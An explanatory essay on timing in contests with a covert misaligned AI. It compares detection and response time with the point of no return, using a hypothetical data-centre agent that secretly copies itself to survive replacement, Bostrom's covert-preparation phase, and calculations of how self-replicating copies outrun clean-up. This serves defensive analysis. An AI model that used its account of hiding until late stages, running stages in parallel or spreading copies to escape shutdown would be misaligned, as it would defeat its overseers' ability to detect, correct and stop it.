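# Time to detection versus time to irreversible harm in contests with a misaligned AI

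## Why timing matters when an AI attacks in secret

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. If it were capable enough, people might lose the ability to stop it. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) call this loss of control, meaning that human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the outcome may be catastrophic.

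Whether a secret attack causes irreversible harm depends partly on time. An AI that means to do lasting harm will usually need time to prepare. The defenders, meaning the people, institutions and AI systems trying to stop the attack, also need time to notice something, work out what it is, and act. The attack fails if they finish before the AI does. Otherwise, they may still find the AI and switch it off, but they can't undo the harm.

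*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the danger into motive, capability and the evasion of monitoring. Motive and capability determine whether there is an attack to worry about, and evasion makes it a race between detection and irreversible harm, because an attacker caught on the first day has no head start.

This section considers a case in which one capable AI is misaligned and the defenders have their own AI systems, which read logs, check code and hunt for intruders. This assumption favors the defenders. Holden Karnofsky, who works at the AI company Anthropic, says in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2025, that people would be in serious trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons. A lone attacker is outnumbered from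 the start, so the question is how it could still win.

The attack must also be deliberate, meaning the AI chose the harm as an end or as a step towards power over people. A system that malfunctions or takes a forbidden shortcut on an assigned task can do a lot of damage, but it has no plan against the defenders.

### Why the attacker would hide

*Superintelligence 8*, a summary for an online reading group, outlines the four phases of an AI takeover that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. First, researchers build an AI that is good at improving AI. The AI then becomes the main force behind its own improvement. Next, it prepares in secret by making a robust long-term plan, pretending to be nice, and escaping human control if it needs to. Finally, it carries out the plan in the open.

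The key moment for timing is when the AI moves from covert preparation to open action. Bostrom says this happens when the AI has become strong enough to do without secrecy. On his account, the attack becomes obvious at about the time the AI judges that being seen can no longer hurt it, which is a problem for anyone who plans to wait until then to respond.

An AI with bad aims has reason to hide them until then because, early on, the defenders can retrain it, cut its access or shut it down, and they will if they learn what it is after. It therefore has as much reason to behave well under observation as an AI with good aims, so good behaviour by a capable system is weak evidence about what it wants.

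This doesn't require an AI as powerful as the one Bostrom had in mind. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence facing humanity to a man facing a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant facing a mouse. If Davis is right, the attacker will take much longer to reach the point where force no longer threatens it, and perhaps never will. That helps the defenders, but it also gives the attacker more reason to stay hidden in the meantime.

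Karnofsky suggested in an interview with Rob Wiblin that a misaligned AI's best strategy may be to be helpful, harm nobody, and wait while people hand it more and more of the economy, until "things are over before they start". Wiblin objected that a newer model may replace the AI before the wait pays off. Karnofsky agreed that this could give the AI a deadline and push it into riskier moves, such as tampering with the training of its successors. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that writing on AI risk dwells on swift attacks and neglects a patient, covert AI with no limit on its lifespan. That may be true, but Wiblin's objection applies most strongly to an AI that waits this long. Waiting for decades makes sense only if the AI expects its successors to share its aims, or expects nobody to replace it.

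### One attack, moment by moment

Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent to run its data centres, and the agent has acquired an aim nobody gave it, to keep running after the company replaces it. It plans to copy itself to so many outside machines that nobody could find and remove every copy. The example is invented, and the day counts only make the order of events easier to follow.

| Day | Moment | What happens |
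|---|---|---|
| 0 | Preparation starts | The agent begins acquiring outside computing capacity under cover of its ordinary work |
| 20 | First visible sign | A charge that matches no project appears in the company's accounts |
| 50 | Recognition | An auditing AI flags the charge, and a security engineer reads the flag and sees that it calls for a response |
| 53 | Accident ruled out | Engineers establish that neither a billing error nor a faulty script explains the charge |
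| 60 | Attribution | The evidence points to the agent rather than to an employee or outside hackers |
| 62 | Decision | The directors agree to shut the agent down, knowing that deliveries will stop for two days |
| 65 | Attacker stopped | The company shuts down the agent and every copy it can find |

The *first visible sign* is the first evidence that an outside observer could have seen. Here it was in the accounts for thirty days. *Recognition* comes only when someone able to respond understands that the sign calls for a response, so a flag that nobody reads doesn't count. Recognition can come long after the first visible sign. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before its agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

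*Detection time* runs from the start of preparation to recognition, which is fifty days in the example. Network security has a similar measure called *dwell time*, the time an intruder spends inside a computer network before anyone discovers them. But dwell time starts with the break-in, and an attacker may have been preparing long before that.

*Response time* runs from recognition until the attacker is stopped, which was fifteen days here. It took twelve days to find out what had happened and who had done it, and then for the directors to decide what to do. Stopping the attacker took the other three.

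At least part of that twelve-day delay is justified, because attribution can take time. *Attribution* means establishing who or what carried out an act, with as much certainty as a given decision needs, and some decisions need a lot. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a RAND crisis exercise that they ran four times with about fifty players in all, most of them analysts and the rest current or former officials. The players, acting as the president's senior security advisers, first faced a massive cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They didn't know who or what was behind it. If China had done it, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. It would have been very hard to do both. They also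 wanted some way to tell an accident from an intentional attack. A game week later, the players learned from the scenario that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A real government would have to find that out while the attack was still going on.

The steps also don't have to happen in the table's order. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes intervention as a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, but adds that the steps can overlap, and that automatic limits or a precautionary shutdown can take effect before anyone understands the problem. The freight company could have frozen the suspicious account on day 50, before settling who was responsible.

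### The moment the table leaves out

The *point of no return* is the moment after which defenders can no longer prevent or undo the harm. In the example, this happens when the copies have spread too widely to remove them all. The *time to irreversible harm* runs from the start of preparation to that moment, which is not fixed to any particular row of the table.

If the irreversible harm happens on day 90, the company wins with 25 days to spare. This spare time is the *margin*, the time to irreversible harm minus detection time and response time. If the harm happens on day 61, the company loses because its directors are still deciding what to do, even though the culprit is known. On day 30, the charge is in the accounts but nobody has looked at it. On day 10, there is nothing yet to look at, so the whole investigation takes place after the harm is done.

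In practice, all four versions could look the same from inside the company. In each, the same flag comes up on day 50, the same people hold the same meetings, and the agent goes offline on day 65. The point of no return can pass without anyone noticing. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly note that once harmful effects have spread into other systems, switching off the source may prevent further damage without undoing the earlier damage.

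The *critical detection point* is the last stage of an attack at which recognition still leaves enough time to respond. It is calculated by working backwards from the point of no return. If the company needs fifteen days to respond and the point of no return is day 90, it must recognize the attack by day 75. If the point of no return is day 30, it must recognize the attack by day 15. If the first visible sign then doesn't appear until day 20, the company has only ten days to respond, five fewer than it needs. This is an *attack without usable warning*, meaning one whose first visible sign comes at or after the critical detection point.

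### Why stronger defenders can lose

Defenders can't use most of their strength against an AI until somebody has found a target and decided to act. This limits a reasonable case for optimism about a lone attacker. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the side with 90% of the resources has usually won in the past, and that responsible companies could have their own AIs detect and counter rogue ones. This seems right for an open fight, but a secret attack can leave defenders without a target. The freight company could have shut its agent down on any day from the first, but nobody decided to until day 62. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that where a safeguard depends on somebody recognising the danger, late or unreliable detection can leave a working safeguard unused.

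Delay can also reduce the advantage itself. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Many players in the RAND exercise thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the rogue agents had spread through the world's computer systems, and one group noted that the agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications that a joint response would need. Their pessimism should be discounted somewhat because the scenario stipulated the spread. It is evidence of how experienced people judge that position, but not of how fast a real AI could reach it.

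An attacker is also harder to shut down if it runs things that people need, because the shutdown hurts those people. The longer it has been running these things, the fewer people remember how to manage without it. The directors of the freight company hesitated over two days of lost deliveries, and a government would have better reasons to hesitate if a shutdown affected a hospital network or a payment system.

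Defenders' AI systems can shorten much of this delay. They can read every line of the accounts on the day it appears, which might have brought recognition forward by nearly thirty days. But they can't make up for a lack of authority to decide on a response. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, so a very fast detector may give an early warning to an organisation that doesn't know what to do with it.

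### Slow attacks

A secret attack need not be quick. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) contrasts an overt, rapid takeover with an accumulative loss of control, in which threats and vulnerabilities build up until they reach a trigger point. A slow attack gives defenders more time, but that time is useful only if they know an attack is under way. If the AI gains its position through a long series of delegations, each of which was sensible when someone approved it, there may never be a day when anything looks like an attack.

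Everyone can see a disaster without recognising that an AI caused it. Karnofsky describes an "AI Chernobyl" that nobody ever traces to an AI. Many business customers use AI models under agreements that delete every interaction, so if an AI did something terrible with a person's credentials, the remaining records might make it look as if the person did it. People might never identify the AI as the attacker, and in that case a time to irreversible harm of ten years is no better than one of ten days.

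Slow loss of control can also happen without an attacker, when people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The literature calls this passive loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through AI disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. So even in a deliberate attack, the point of no return should be dated to when people lose the ability to prevent or repair the harm, whether or not an AI controls anything by then.

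### What an analyst has to ask, and in what order

An analysis should start with what would be lost and when that loss would become impossible to prevent or undo. Detection time is easier to measure, but it is only informative when compared with the time the attack needs. For example, detecting an attack after fifty days would be quick if the attack needs two years, but too late if it needs only a month.

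The analyst next has to estimate when defenders would notice the attack. That depends on when the first visible sign would appear, who could see it, and how long they would take to recognise it if it looked like ordinary business. The analyst can't estimate this from past incidents alone, because a hidden attacker has some choice about when to move and may time its move around the defenders' habits. The analyst therefore also has to ask when such an AI would act, and whether any sign would come early enough to use.

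Defenders can start working out their response only after they recognise that something is wrong. They then have to ask whether it was an accident or an attack, who or what did it, and how sure they need to be before each action they might take. They rarely need the same certainty for every action. The players in the RAND exercise couldn't settle on a policy towards China without knowing who was responsible, but Smith and colleagues record several steps that the players would have taken regardless, including hardening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Defenders can start steps like these at recognition, while the investigation continues.

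## How to compare warning time with the time left

Makers of bank vaults describe them by how long they can withstand a cutting torch. In *Time Based Security*, Winn Schwartau (1999) applied the same idea to computer networks. His rule is that the defenders win if P > D + R, where P is the time a barrier holds, D is the time it takes to detect the attack and R is the time it takes to react.

In a later magazine article, Schwartau applies the rule to a jewellery shop. One hammer blow breaks the window, so P is zero. The alarm goes off within a second, and the robbers expect to have two minutes before the police come. The shop is exposed for 121 seconds, and the owner can ask how much a robber could carry off in that time. Schwartau also sets P to zero for networks, because nobody can measure how long a firewall will hold. Suppose a network takes ten seconds to detect an attack and two minutes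 to alert someone, who then needs five minutes to reach a keyboard and two more to make the repair. The network is exposed for 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Schwartau adds that the alert step can itself take as long as 64 hours.

Exposure is a good measure of theft, where the loss grows by the minute. Irreversible harm has a threshold, the point of no return, so the time until that point, H, replaces P. Defenders are in time if H > D + R, or equivalently if the margin, H − D − R, is positive.

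H and D must start from the same moment. If the freight company's engineers had counted detection time from the stray charge on day 20 but left H at 90, they would have found a margin of 45 days instead of the correct 25. An analyst makes the same mistake by comparing a dwell time from network security with an H that includes earlier preparation. Days in which nobody could have noticed anything add equally to H and D, so an analyst can leave them out of both without changing the margin.

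Even very fast detection can't make up for a slow response. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, give the example of an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot who hijacked his own flight in February 2014. He told ground control himself, so detection took almost no time. But the Swiss Air Force did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays, and the plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m.

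### The critical detection point

Calculating the margin requires a single number for D, which nobody has before an attack. But an analyst may have a rough idea of how likely the defenders are to notice each stage, and physical security engineers have a method that uses such estimates to compare warning time with the time left.

Mary Lynn Garcia, who spent much of her career at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote the textbook *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2001). One of her principles is that "delay without detection is not effective" (quoted in Purvis, 2013, *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*). If the police take 20 minutes to arrive, the barriers have to hold a burglar for more than 20 minutes after the alarm.

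In the *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual*, the Sandia engineers Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor (2007) prefer a measure they call timely detection, which is the chance of detecting an intruder by the critical detection point. To find that point, they add up the delays backward from the target until the total just exceeds the guards' response time. They reject using the total delay from all the barriers by itself, because the guards may not know that anyone is there. They also reject using the total chance of detection by itself, because detection may come only at the last door.

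Suppose an attack has four consecutive stages, lasting 20, 10, 8 and 5 days. H is 43 days, and the defenders need 12 days to respond. Each percentage in the table is the chance that somebody recognises the attack by the end of that stage, if nobody recognised it in an earlier stage. For simplicity, recognition always comes on the last day of a stage.

| Stage | Length | Days left at its end | Chance of recognition | Time for a 12-day response? |
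|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 days | 23 | 5% | Yes |
| 2 | 10 days | 13 | 20% | Yes |
| 3 | 8 days | 5 | 60% | No |
| 4 | 5 days | 0 | 90% | No |

The attack has about a 3% chance (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.10) of getting through all four stages unrecognised, so the defenders have about a 97% chance of noticing it at some point. But the critical detection point is the end of stage 2, and the attack has a 76% chance (0.95 × 0.80) of getting that far unrecognised. The defenders therefore have only a 24% chance of noticing it in time. A company that reported only the 97% to its directors would badly mislead them, even though the figure is correct.

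The convention about last days slightly affects the chance of being in time. Day 31 is twelve days before the end and one day into stage 3. If an attack that is still hidden has the same chance of being recognized on each day of that stage, the chance of being in time rises to about 32%.

The example is more useful for comparing improvements. Making recognition certain in stage 4 leaves the chance of recognition in time at 24%. Doubling the chance of recognition in stage 2, from 20% to 40%, raises it to 43%. Cutting the response from 12 days to 4 raises it to 70%, because recognition at the end of stage 3 is then early enough. Obstacles that slow stage 4 by eight days also raise it to 70%, but the same obstacles in stage 1 leave it at 24%, which is why Whitehead and colleagues don't count delay that comes before detection.

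That last result depends on the kind of detector. A sensor on a door has one chance to catch an intruder, however long the intruder took to reach the door. Someone who reads the logs every morning gets another chance with each extra day, so in that case early delay has some value.

### When recognition could come on any day

The simplest assumption for defenders who keep looking is that they recognise the attack at a constant rate, λ. This means that on each day the attack remains hidden, they are as likely to recognise it as on any other day. *Defense in Depth* (2019) recommends this assumption when there is no reason to think an attacker becomes more or less detectable over time. The rate is one divided by the mean detection time, so a mean of 20 days gives a λ of 1/20 per day.

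With a constant rate, the chance that nobody has recognised the attack after t days is exp(−λt). The defenders are in time if recognition comes within the first H − R days. Hence:

Chance of being in time = 1 − exp(−λ(H − R)) when H exceeds R, and zero otherwise.

Suppose that H is 30 days, R is 10 days and the mean detection time is 20 days. The defenders then have 20 days to detect the AI, and their chance of doing so is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. A calculation from averages alone would give a margin of zero, because the mean detection time plus the response time is also 30 days. The chance is better than even because most detections come earlier than the mean, balanced by a few that come very late.

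If the company can make only one improvement, cutting the response from 10 days to 2 would raise the chance to 75%, while halving the mean detection time to 10 days would raise it to 86%. Even an instant response would give only 78%. Halving the mean detection time has the same effect as doubling the window, and the company can't double its 20-day window by responding faster because the response takes only 10 days. A faster response can match halving the mean detection time only where responding takes at least half of H. If R were 20 days, for example, the chance would be 39%, and either halving the mean detection time or cutting the response to 10 days would raise it to 63%.

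All of this treats H as known. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives a version in which the time to harm is random as well, with its own constant rate, α. For a fixed response time the chance of prevention becomes λ/(λ + α) × exp(−αR). The first part is the chance that detection comes before harm, and the second is the chance that harm then holds off until the response is complete. Putting the same numbers into both formulas, with 30 days as the average time to harm in the second, changes the ranking:

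| Time to irreversible harm | No improvement | Response cut from 10 days to 2 | Mean detection time halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 days | 63% | 75% | 86% |
| Random, 30 days on average | 43% | 56% | 54% |

Every chance is lower, and the faster response is now slightly better. When harm could come at any time, each day spent responding to a detected attack is another day on which the defenders may lose, which limits what better detection can achieve. In the numerical example in *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance*, where harm takes 50 seconds on average, detection takes 10 and mitigation takes 30, the chance of prevention is 46%. Instant detection would raise it only to 55%.

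Assuming a constant rate of harm is too pessimistic for an attack that needs weeks of preparation, because it allows the harm to happen on the first day, while assuming a fixed H is too optimistic, because nobody will know H to the day. The truth is probably somewhere between the two rows, so an analyst shouldn't recommend detection over response, or the reverse, without saying how uncertain H is.

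### How nuclear inspectors make the comparison

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes this comparison as part of its work checking that states don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The 2022 edition of its Safeguards Glossary defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of material at which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The current values are 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium.

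*Conversion time* is the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal components of a weapon. The IAEA's estimate pessimistically assumes that the state already has the facilities, has tested the processes and has built all the non-nuclear parts. It excludes the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device. The agency uses the estimate to decide how soon its inspectors must be able to detect a diversion. Its glossary also defines "detection time", but as the time *available* for detection, so the term refers to a deadline and not to D as used here.

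The deadlines used to be simple. Cochran (2005) quotes the timeliness goals from the then-current edition in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. They applied to states where the IAEA had not ruled out undeclared nuclear activity.

| Material | Conversion time (IAEA, 2022) | Timeliness goal (quoted by Cochran) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
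| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA now designs a safeguards approach for each state, with performance targets such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a set period. Such targets are closer to the probability calculation above than a flat deadline is.

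Cochran, who worked on nuclear policy at the environmental group NRDC, accepted the estimate of 7–10 days. By his reckoning, Los Alamos had made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he found the one-month goal puzzling, because a state could finish the components weeks before the detection deadline. If inspectors came every 30 days and a state began a ten-day conversion on a random date, an inspection would fall within those ten days only a third of the time. A state that knew the schedule could start just after one inspection and finish before the next.

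His more serious objection is that even a detection goal as short as the conversion time would leave no time for diplomatic pressure, and not enough for the agency's staff to report to its Board of Governors and the Board to report to the UN Security Council. If Cochran is right, then R exceeds H for the most dangerous materials, and the constant-rate formula gives zero no matter how many inspections there are. The remedy would have to be agreeing on a response in advance or lengthening H, for instance by keeping such material out of a state's reach.

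The safeguards may still help, because their stated purpose includes deterring diversion through the risk of early detection. A state faces consequences if it is caught, even if it has already finished its weapon. Deterrence helps less against a misaligned AI, which may expect that nobody will be able to punish it once it has succeeded.

### Attackers who don't follow the table

The four-stage example assumed that the attacker finishes each stage before starting the next. An AI that can run many copies of itself has less reason to work that way than a small group of people. If it runs stages 3 and 4 side by side, the whole attack takes 38 days, only five fewer than before. But that leaves eight days after stage 2, and the defenders need 12. The critical detection point therefore moves back to the end of stage 1, and the defenders' chance of being in time falls from 24% to 5%. Running stages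 1 and 2 side by side instead saves the attacker ten days but leaves the defenders' chance at 24%. When stages run in parallel, H is the length of the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. The defenders' chance depends mostly on how much of that chain remains once the attack becomes easy to detect.

Hurrying may also help the attacker even if it makes the attacker easier to notice. If the attacker in the constant-rate case with H at 30 days works twice as fast and leaves twice as many traces a day, H falls to 15 days and the mean detection time falls to 10. The total evidence is the same, but the chance of responding in time drops from 63% to 39% because the response still takes ten days. Whether an attacker would prefer to hurry or wait depends on many other factors, including when it chooses to begin.

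Whitehead and colleagues assume the worst about a clever intruder, who avoids detection until the critical detection point and then moves as fast as possible without trying to hide. They also consider every route into the plant and judge the whole system by the one with the lowest chance of interruption, which they call the critical path. If one route offers a 24% chance of stopping the attack in time and another offers 10%, the defenders should count on 10%. Spending money on the better-guarded route doesn't raise that figure until the worse one improves.

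This is a sensible rule for a building, where engineers can list the doors, walls and ducts, but a capable AI may find a route nobody has listed. The true figure may then be lower than the result for the listed routes, but not higher.

The engineers add that an insider may start at any point along the path. An AI agent working inside the company is an insider, and its ordinary permissions may already include the access an outsider would need stages 1 and 2 to acquire. If it starts at stage 3, the attack takes 13 days and the response takes 12. Defenders who recognize the attack at the end of that stage are a week too late, and under the table's convention their chance of responding in time is zero.

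Defenders can also act without detecting an attack. Farhang and Grossklags turn Schwartau's quantities into a game in which the attacker breaks in secretly and the defender restores the system to a known safe state at regular intervals. They then calculate how often the defender should restore it. A company that rebuilds its servers every three weeks may defeat a 30-day attack it never detects, if the attacker has no foothold elsewhere.

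### What guessed inputs can still establish

Few real incidents have exact timings. Farhang and Grossklags searched a public database of security breaches and found 1,795 incidents of hacking or malware. Only 150 had an exact discovery time, and only five had an exact figure for how long the thieves took to get the data out. Four of those five also had a figure for discovery, and in all four the theft was finished between three days and about ten months before it was discovered. The database consists of publicly disclosed breaches, so it probably misses many attacks that were stopped early. These are also thefts by people, so they don't directly measure how long an AI would need to do irreversible harm.

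Averages can also overstate the defenders' chances. Suppose that one attack in four leaves nothing for them to find, and that they recognise the others after 15 days on average. The average detection rate is still 1/20 per day, but with a 20-day window the chance of recognising an attack in time is 55%, not the 63% that the average rate implies. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* proves that this holds generally for repeated attempts at a task, where using the average difficulty instead of the actual spread makes the results look too good.

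Response time is the easiest of the three to measure, since an organisation can hold a drill, but the measurement goes out of date. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "control lag", in which developers change AI systems faster than anyone can assess the changes and adapt the safeguards. If a company measured a 12-day response time last spring, that figure may not apply to an agent that has since gained new tools and permissions.

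A model with uncertain inputs can still show which inputs most affect the outcome. The research group EleutherAI modelled a related race, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors while human overseers try to keep up. Under the group's central estimates, uncooperative behaviour settles at about 25% of that work, well above the 10% that the researchers treat as high risk. They have little confidence in the 25% figure, but when they varied the inputs, three changes would each bring the share just under 10%: halving the rate at which cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems, making uncooperative systems about 30% worse at propagating themselves, or making detection and repair three to six times as effective.

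An analyst can treat the margin in the same way. Suppose the analyst can say only that H is between 20 and 60 days, R between 10 and 25, and the mean detection time between 10 and 40. With a fixed H and a constant rate of recognition, the chance of being in time could then be anything from zero to 99%, which is useless as a forecast. The ranges can still help set priorities, because better detection can't help in cases where the response takes longer than the attack. The company can't rule those cases out until its longest plausible response is below 20 days, so it should shorten the response before buying a more expensive detector.

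An analyst can also work backwards from the chance that the company wants of finishing its response in time. For a 90% chance, the mean detection time must be no more than (H − R) divided by 2.3. With a ten-day response, that limit is about 4 days if H is 20 days, and about 22 days if H is 60.

One can also solve for H. A company with a mean detection time of 20 days and a response time of 10 days has a 90% chance of stopping an attack in time only if the attack takes at least 56 days. Its engineers may not know how long an attack would take, but they may well be able to say whether any attack could pass the point of no return in less than 56 days. If they can describe even one that could, the company knows that its chance of stopping that attack is below 90%.

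## How to find the point of no return

The freight company's point of no return was the day its agent had more copies than anyone could find and remove. An attack can also become irreversible by causing damage that nobody can repair. An agent that wipes a country's land records, including the backups, has done permanent harm even if engineers delete it the same afternoon. A third way is for people to lose the ability to decide on a response. If the ministers who could order a shutdown get all their information from the agent, they may never think to order one, even if it would work.

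These losses can happen on different days, so an analyst should date them separately and then ask which one makes the harm in question irreversible. If the harm is the loss of the records, H ends when the last backup is lost, and removing the agent later won't restore them. If the harm is something the copies would do next month, H ends when they become too numerous to remove, provided defenders have no other way to block them. H does not end merely because a copy survives somewhere it can do nothing, such as on a television box.

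### When influence runs out

In *The date of AI Takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues for planning around the day when people working to reduce the risk of an AI takeover can no longer reduce it much, rather than the day when AIs are firmly in political control, which is how people usually picture a takeover. The first may come years before the second.

In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a superhuman AI is still contained, but nobody knows how to give it the right aims, other developers are about to build and release their own versions, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. The conquest might take years, but the outcome is already settled. In another, weaker AIs earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. He also imagines AI persuasion tools making public debate so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously. He quotes the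 philosopher Toby Ord, who also wants people to focus on when they can still do something about a catastrophe rather than when it happens.

This fits the definition of H, but in Kokotajlo's examples the outcome may be settled before any AI begins a secret attack. H would then be zero or negative, and even detecting the attack instantly wouldn't help.

Nobody can observe the point of no return as it passes, because it depends on what would have happened if people had tried to act. If they never try, they may not learn even afterwards when it became too late. Kokotajlo concedes part of this, writing that people may lose influence gradually over several years and that the loss may already have begun. An analyst who enters a single day into the formula is therefore claiming to know a date that nobody knows.

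Defenders may not be able to name the exact day of the point of no return, but they can watch the quantities that determine it, as nuclear inspectors do when they count kilograms of plutonium. In an AI attack, defenders could compare the number of machines known to hold copies of the AI with the number they can clear, or check whether their latest attempt to restore from backups succeeded.

Such proxies are more useful for damage and removal than for the ability to decide. A smooth shutdown drill with a cooperating AI is weak evidence that shutdown would work if the AI stopped cooperating. An attacker that knows which proxy the defenders watch can also try to keep it low. Both are reasons to act well before a proxy reaches its estimated limit. But placing the point of no return too early is also harmful, because defenders who wrongly believe they have lost may give up.

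### What fixes the date

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. If an AI copies its weights out of the company, the point of no return depends on whether defenders can still reach every copy. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) describes a short "self-exfiltration window", in which a capable AI has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify and cut off. The window closes once the AI has backups elsewhere. Gruetzemacher warns that dormant copies could restart after defenders relax, so defenders should count every place the file could have gone, even if no copy seems to be running there.

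For a spreading pathogen, the point of no return comes when there are more infections than health workers can trace and isolate. This usually happens well before hospitals fill up, and it may go unnoticed if the disease spreads before it causes symptoms. The analyst also has to say which harm H refers to, because the first death is irreversible too but happens at a different time from the loss of control over the epidemic.

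For damaged infrastructure, the point of no return depends on reserves and repair times. Suppose an attack breaks a city's water pumps, the city has ten days of water in storage, and repairs take four days. Engineers can start as late as day six without anyone losing water. If repairs take three weeks because nobody stocks the parts, a shortage is certain from the moment the pumps break, although the taps will run for another ten days. Stocking spare pumps would delay the point of no return without making the attack easier to detect.

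Captured institutions are the hardest case. Their point of no return is the last day on which people who object could get an order issued and carried out. Gruetzemacher calls passive loss of control that builds up over years "slow capture". He classes it as accidental, but a patient attacker could encourage it. An office can at least test for it by working without the AI for a week.

### When copies outrun the clean-up

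With self-spreading copies, the date depends on a race between copying and clearing. Suppose that the number of copies doubles every three days, each on its own host machine, and that defenders can clear at most 1,000 hosts in one coordinated sweep. The time until the copies reach that limit is:

H = doubling time × log₂(hosts defenders can clear ÷ copies at the start)

Starting from one copy, the AI needs about ten doublings, so H is about 30 days. Starting from 100 copies, it needs 3.3 doublings, and H is about 10 days.

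| | From 1 copy | From 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3 days, 1,000 hosts cleared | 30 days | 10 days |
| Defenders can clear 10,000 hosts | 40 days | 20 days |
| Doubling slows to every 6 days | 60 days | 20 days |

Increasing clean-up capacity tenfold gives defenders only ten more days before the point of no return, wherever the AI starts. Halving the rate of spread doubles the time remaining, so it helps most when defenders begin early.

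If the response takes 15 days, as the freight company's did, defenders have until day 15 to recognise an attack that starts from one copy. By then there are only 32 copies, and probably very little to see. If the AI starts from 100 copies, H is shorter than the time the response takes, so even detecting the attack on the first day would be too late.

After an incomplete sweep, the AI spreads again at the same rate. If defenders clear 999 of 1,000 hosts, the AI is back to 1,000 copies in 30 days. If they miss 100, it takes 10 days, and by then they may need a new method because the AI has seen the old one.

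If defenders clear hosts steadily instead of in one sweep, the limit depends on how fast they work. Copies that double every three days grow by 26% a day, so a team that clears 100 hosts a day can stop the number from growing only if there are no more than about 385 copies when it starts. Growth from a single copy passes that number on about day 26.

The doubling must also stop at some point. If the AI could gain access to only 800 machines capable of running it, it would never reach 1,000 copies, so it would never reach this point of no return.

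### Whether AI agents can copy and sustain themselves

AI agents have become much better at copying models onto other machines. The UK AI Security Institute found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that success on its simplified self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the fuller task of breaking into a server and installing a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%.

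The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a smaller, openly available model instead. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, copied itself in 33% of runs. In a separate trial, it spread through a chain of machines on three continents, making three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

That is about 54 minutes per copy. If every copy had kept copying at that pace, one would have become 1,000 in about nine hours. By comparison, Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder. Spreading through the real internet would be much harder, because the researchers gave each target server one easy weakness and no layers of defence, and told the agent where to find it. Each server also needed a powerful graphics processor, which few machines facing the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main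 bottleneck.

Smaller models may ease that bottleneck. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at Anthropic with cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. A small model, with 9 billion parameters, got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tested. Small models still made mistakes when they had to carry out all the steps of replication in sequence. But stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match them by the end of 2026. They expect such copies to double in number over days, the range used in the example above, and note that there would be no central place to shut them off.

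Unreliable AI agents can still spread. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), researchers released an AI-driven worm into an isolated network. Individual agents were fragile, but surviving copies could keep retrying a difficult machine until one got in.

There is less evidence that agents can keep themselves running for long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that agents couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing and lost track of longer tasks. The second finding will have become outdated quickly, because by the report's figure the length of the tasks agents can complete has doubled every seven months since 2019. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that agents could soon earn enough to pay for their own operation, and points to people who already use them for trading and freelance work. It bases this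 on existing techniques, not on an agent that has supported itself.

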